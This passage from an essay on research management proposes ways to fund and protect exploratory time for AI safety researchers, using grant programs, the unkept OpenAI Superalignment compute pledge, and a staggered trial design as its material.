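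Researchers also need computing, since a free week is of little use to someone who spends it waiting for access to chips. Early tests often cost little. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs courses on AI safety, described its first 77 small grants in *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants*. Most paid for computing or access to AI models, typically a few hundred dollars each. At $500 a person, a shared free week for 20 researchers would need $10,000 for computing. Longer projects may need far more, so every award from the reserve should include its own computing budget.

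At the end, each researcher or team should write a page on what they asked, what they tried, what happened and whether anyone should continue. A research fellow at a paint and coatings company told Bertels that exploratory projects there could improve a process, produce a new test method or fill a gap in knowledge, as well as lead to new products. A safety researcher who finds that a popular test cannot distinguish an honest model from a deceptive one has also produced something useful, even if the original idea failed. The organization should keep these pages where new colleagues can search them, since an idea that failed with one generation of models may work with the next.

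Someone also has to decide what happens to a promising result. The organization could name one person who must reply to every researcher's account within a month by adopting the result, paying for the next stage, offering it to another group or explaining why the work should stop. Without such a person, a good method may wait for years, as Scott Aaronson's watermark did at OpenAI. A project that outgrows its organization can seek outside funding. BlueDot Impact's *Grants* lists seed grants of $20,000 to $200,000 for the first 6 to 12 months of a new project or organization.

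The last rule covers when managers may suspend exploration time for emergencies. AI safety has alarming news most weeks, so a manager who may suspend exploration for "important developments" can suspend it permanently. A better rule would allow suspension only when an outside party needs work by a fixed date and only the people who are exploring can do it. For example, an AI company might give the organization three weeks to test a model before release.

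The rule could let the director suspend named people's protected time for up to four weeks, through a written notice that states when it resumes. The organization would then give the lost time back within six months, and a second suspension in the same year would need the board's agreement. If the board keeps agreeing to suspensions, the organization should openly end the scheme and stop advertising it to job applicants.

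### When exploration makes AI more capable

Letting AI safety researchers choose their own projects can lead them to make AI systems more capable, a risk 3M never had to consider. For example, a researcher who wants to test whether an AI agent will deceive its users may first have to make the agent better at long tasks, and an AI company could use that improvement in its products. Researchers following their curiosity may also drift towards work that gives quick, visible gains, which in machine learning often means building a more capable system.

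Assigned projects carry the same risk, but more people usually look at them before they start. A check makes more sense before a large training run or publication, when the stakes rise, because requiring approval for every free afternoon would defeat the purpose of exploration time. A colleague from outside the project could ask whether the work would help companies build more capable systems, and whether a safer version would answer the same question.

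The organization should also define its mission narrowly enough to exclude some projects from the start. Bell Labs gave its researchers freedom within limits it set mainly through hiring, but a small safety group that employs general machine learning engineers has to write its limits down. Those limits will exclude some useful safety work, but that loss is probably smaller than the harm of publishing a method that leaves everyone else less time to work on safety.

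### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power

Organizations can also reserve computing power instead of time. In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced the Superalignment team, which Scott Aaronson belonged to. The team would try to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than humans. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. The team had a set goal and was not free to explore, but the promise is an example of how a reserved share can go wrong.

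Ten months later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that OpenAI had never delivered that share. About six people familiar with the team told Kahn that its computing budget never came close to a fifth of what the company had secured by July 2023. OpenAI gave the team a much smaller amount through the ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Executives routinely refused the team's requests for extra capacity between budgets. By the time of the report, OpenAI had disbanded the team and was reassigning its roughly 25 remaining members.

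All of Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. Jan Leike, one of the two leaders, publicly supported part of their account when he wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Less than one year of the four-year promise had passed. OpenAI could also have argued that other teams' work counted, because it had promised the computing for work on a problem and expected many teams to contribute. Still, a company that was keeping its promise would have had little reason to refuse so many requests from the main team working on that problem.

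The wording was ambiguous. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained whether the team would get 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or very little until the fourth year. The 20 percent also referred to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would become a smaller share of the total as the company grew.

Suppose OpenAI's capacity started at 100 units a year and doubled annually, for a total of 1,500 units over four years. A fifth of the original capacity each year would come to 80 units over the four years, or about 5 percent of the total. If OpenAI had meant 20 units spread over the whole period, the share would be 1.3 percent.

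Kahn's sources also said that after Ilya Sutskever, the other leader, stopped taking part in late 2023, the team had nobody with enough influence to argue for its share. One of them said the shortages had begun earlier. Either way, the team had to persuade the company to provide what it had already publicly promised.

A smaller organization can avoid most of this by promising a fixed amount instead of a percentage. It might reserve $15,000 of computing a quarter, let one named researcher spend it without further approval, carry over whatever is left, and publish the amount spent. Staff and donors could then see within three months whether it had kept its promise.

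### What funders can pay for

Funders can give an organization the most freedom through general support, which is not tied to a project. In early 2025, *A Call for AI Safety Research* from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) offered general support to existing research nonprofits. The funder expected to spend about $40 million over five months, in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. Applicants could also request money for computing or for a single project, typically lasting six months to two years.

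The call listed 21 research areas and set a higher bar for three of them, including new "moonshots" for controlling superhuman AI and conceptual work on its risks. It encouraged applicants to avoid those three. Funders have good reason to be careful with such proposals, because their quality is hard to judge. But the higher bar also means that a researcher with an unusual idea may have done better working at an organization with general support than applying with a project.

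General support works less well when it makes up only a small part of an organization's income. Suppose a group has a budget of $4 million, of which $3 million is tied to projects. Paying for a 6 percent reserve entirely from the remaining $1 million would use 24 percent of that money. The group could instead ask every funder to pay the same 6 percent charge, as customers of the US national laboratories do for LDRD. Funders may refuse, but they will know what the charge is for.

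Donors can fairly complain if money they gave for safety tests pays for exploration time instead. The organization should list exploration time in its budget and report each year how much of it staff used, what they tried and what failed. It should not promise a discovery, because that would push staff back towards projects that are likely to succeed.

Organizations with uncertain income have difficulty promising long leave. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million in its 2026 rounds and to announce its recommendations throughout the fall. Applicants needed a separate "speculation grant" to be sure they would be considered. An organization that depends on a round like this can hardly promise a researcher in June that it will pay for her leave the following spring.

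A funder could solve that problem by adding leave to a renewal. For the 20 researchers, two sabbaticals a year would add about $113,000 to a $4 million grant. The funder would also have to expect 26 fewer person-weeks of work or pay for replacements; otherwise, colleagues would do the missing work unpaid. Universities usually require people to return after a sabbatical, but a safety funder has reason to hesitate before copying that rule. Someone who learns on leave that they would do better work elsewhere may help the field more by leaving, as Holden Karnofsky perhaps did. No major AI safety funder appears to advertise renewals of this kind, so an organization would probably have to propose one.

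### Paying people directly

Funders can also pay researchers directly. Coefficient Giving accepts applications for periods of career exploration, and one of its examples is a professor who wants a one-year sabbatical to explore ways to contribute to AI safety or governance. It aims to review most proposals within six weeks. It looks for people who cannot find enough funding elsewhere, and may turn down anyone with equivalent support. The program therefore suits people entering the field better than it suits tired employees whose organizations could pay for their leave.

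BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* range from $20,000 to $200,000 and come with advice and introductions. By late 2026, BlueDot had awarded 84 grants, averaging about $63,000. It accepts applicants who don't yet know how they will contribute if they have a serious idea and a way to test it. Recipients cannot hold even a part-time job during the grant, and they return unspent money if they find full-time work. They also send weekly updates on what they produced and how their thinking changed.

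Weekly updates may help a newcomer who would otherwise drift for months, as some of Oxford's research scholars did. They would probably annoy an experienced researcher, who might do better under terms like those of the Howard Hughes appointments. BlueDot has not published a comparison of schedules.

Bryce Cai's grant from Coefficient Giving shows the value of letting people change their plans. He intended to spend three to six months on introductory AI safety projects but switched when SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, offered him an internship. He built a test of how well AI agents can design proteins, and SecureBio then hired him. He estimates that without the grant, he would have moved into AI safety several months later. This modest estimate is believable, but Coefficient Giving chose to publish his story because it ended well.

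Even these grants are too large for a first test of an idea. BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Grants* provide up to $20,000 for time, computing or travel. An application takes about 15 minutes, and BlueDot decides in about five days on average. By late 2026 it had made 1,359 of these grants worth $4.3 million, an average of about $3,200 each. Recipients send a short report within 60 days of finishing.

The condition that recipients get written approval before making a material change to their plans is a bad fit for exploration. A researcher who finds a better question on the second day should not have to wait for permission to pursue it. Funders could instead approve a topic and a spending limit and let the recipient choose the experiments.

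Fast funding decisions matter most when the time horizon is short. Foresight Institute's Secure AI Grant offers larger sums, typically from $10,000 to more than $300,000, to both individuals and organizations. It has four deadlines a year and aims to decide within eight weeks of each, so someone who has an idea the day after a deadline may wait about five months for a decision. EA Funds plans to keep its new Transformative AI Fund open at all times and to publish quarterly reports on what it supports and why, but the fund began with only about $1 million.

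Small grants can pay for an employed researcher's computing but usually not for the employer's lost time. A funder that wants existing safety organizations to explore should probably start with general support and agree in writing that the organization may spend a fixed share of it on work its staff choose. Small grants are more useful for people without an employer and for tests that an employer has no budget for.

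### A trial with a staggered start

AI safety organizations could test these schemes using fairly little staff time. Suppose six organizations of 20 researchers each divide their staff into teams of five, which gives 24 teams. They draw lots to decide which six teams start the scheme in each quarter of a year. Once a team starts, it gets one free week every quarter, and until then it works as usual. The trial would use about 5 percent of total staff time over the year.

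Every team eventually gets the free weeks in a staggered rollout, so organizations may find it easier to accept than a trial that leaves out half their staff. Teams still waiting provide a comparison for teams that already have the free weeks. If a new AI model makes everybody faster in May, it helps both groups, so comparing them within the same quarter avoids mistaking that speedup for an effect of free time. By the fourth quarter no team is still waiting, so those months can show only how much of the time people use.

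The trial could also compare schedules. Half of the teams could take each free week as five consecutive days, and the other half could spread it over ten half days. Both groups would have the same amount of time, so a difference between them would most likely come from the schedule.

Before the first free week, the organizers should write down what they will measure. They should first check whether teams use the week for exploration, because a team that spends it on overdue work has not tested the scheme. The main result might be the number of findings that someone outside the project uses within three months. The organizers should also record whether assigned work arrives on time, how exhausted people feel and how many resign. Outside researchers could rate each team's work without knowing whether that team had started taking free weeks.

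Organizations need to record projects from the first day so that failures aren't forgotten. Before exploring, each researcher would write one sentence about the question and guess the chance of success. Any entry without a result at the end would count as a failure. The entries would also provide real figures for the break-even rule.

A year of records could help even a single organization tell whether its one-week tests succeed about 10 percent of the time or only 2 percent. If 20 people all take the same two free weeks each year, they can run up to 40 tests. At a 10 percent success rate, the organization should expect about four successes and would have only a 1.5 percent chance of seeing none. At 2 percent, it would see none almost half the time.

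A trial this short would miss slow discoveries, such as a new research field that takes three years to develop. It might also understate the benefits, since waiting teams could use a tool that an early team built. It might overstate them if researchers saved their best ideas for their first free week, which is a reason to count results over the whole year.

The organizers should also agree in advance on what would make them stop. For example, if staff use less than half of the promised time for two quarters in a row, managers should either remove more assigned work or withdraw the promise.
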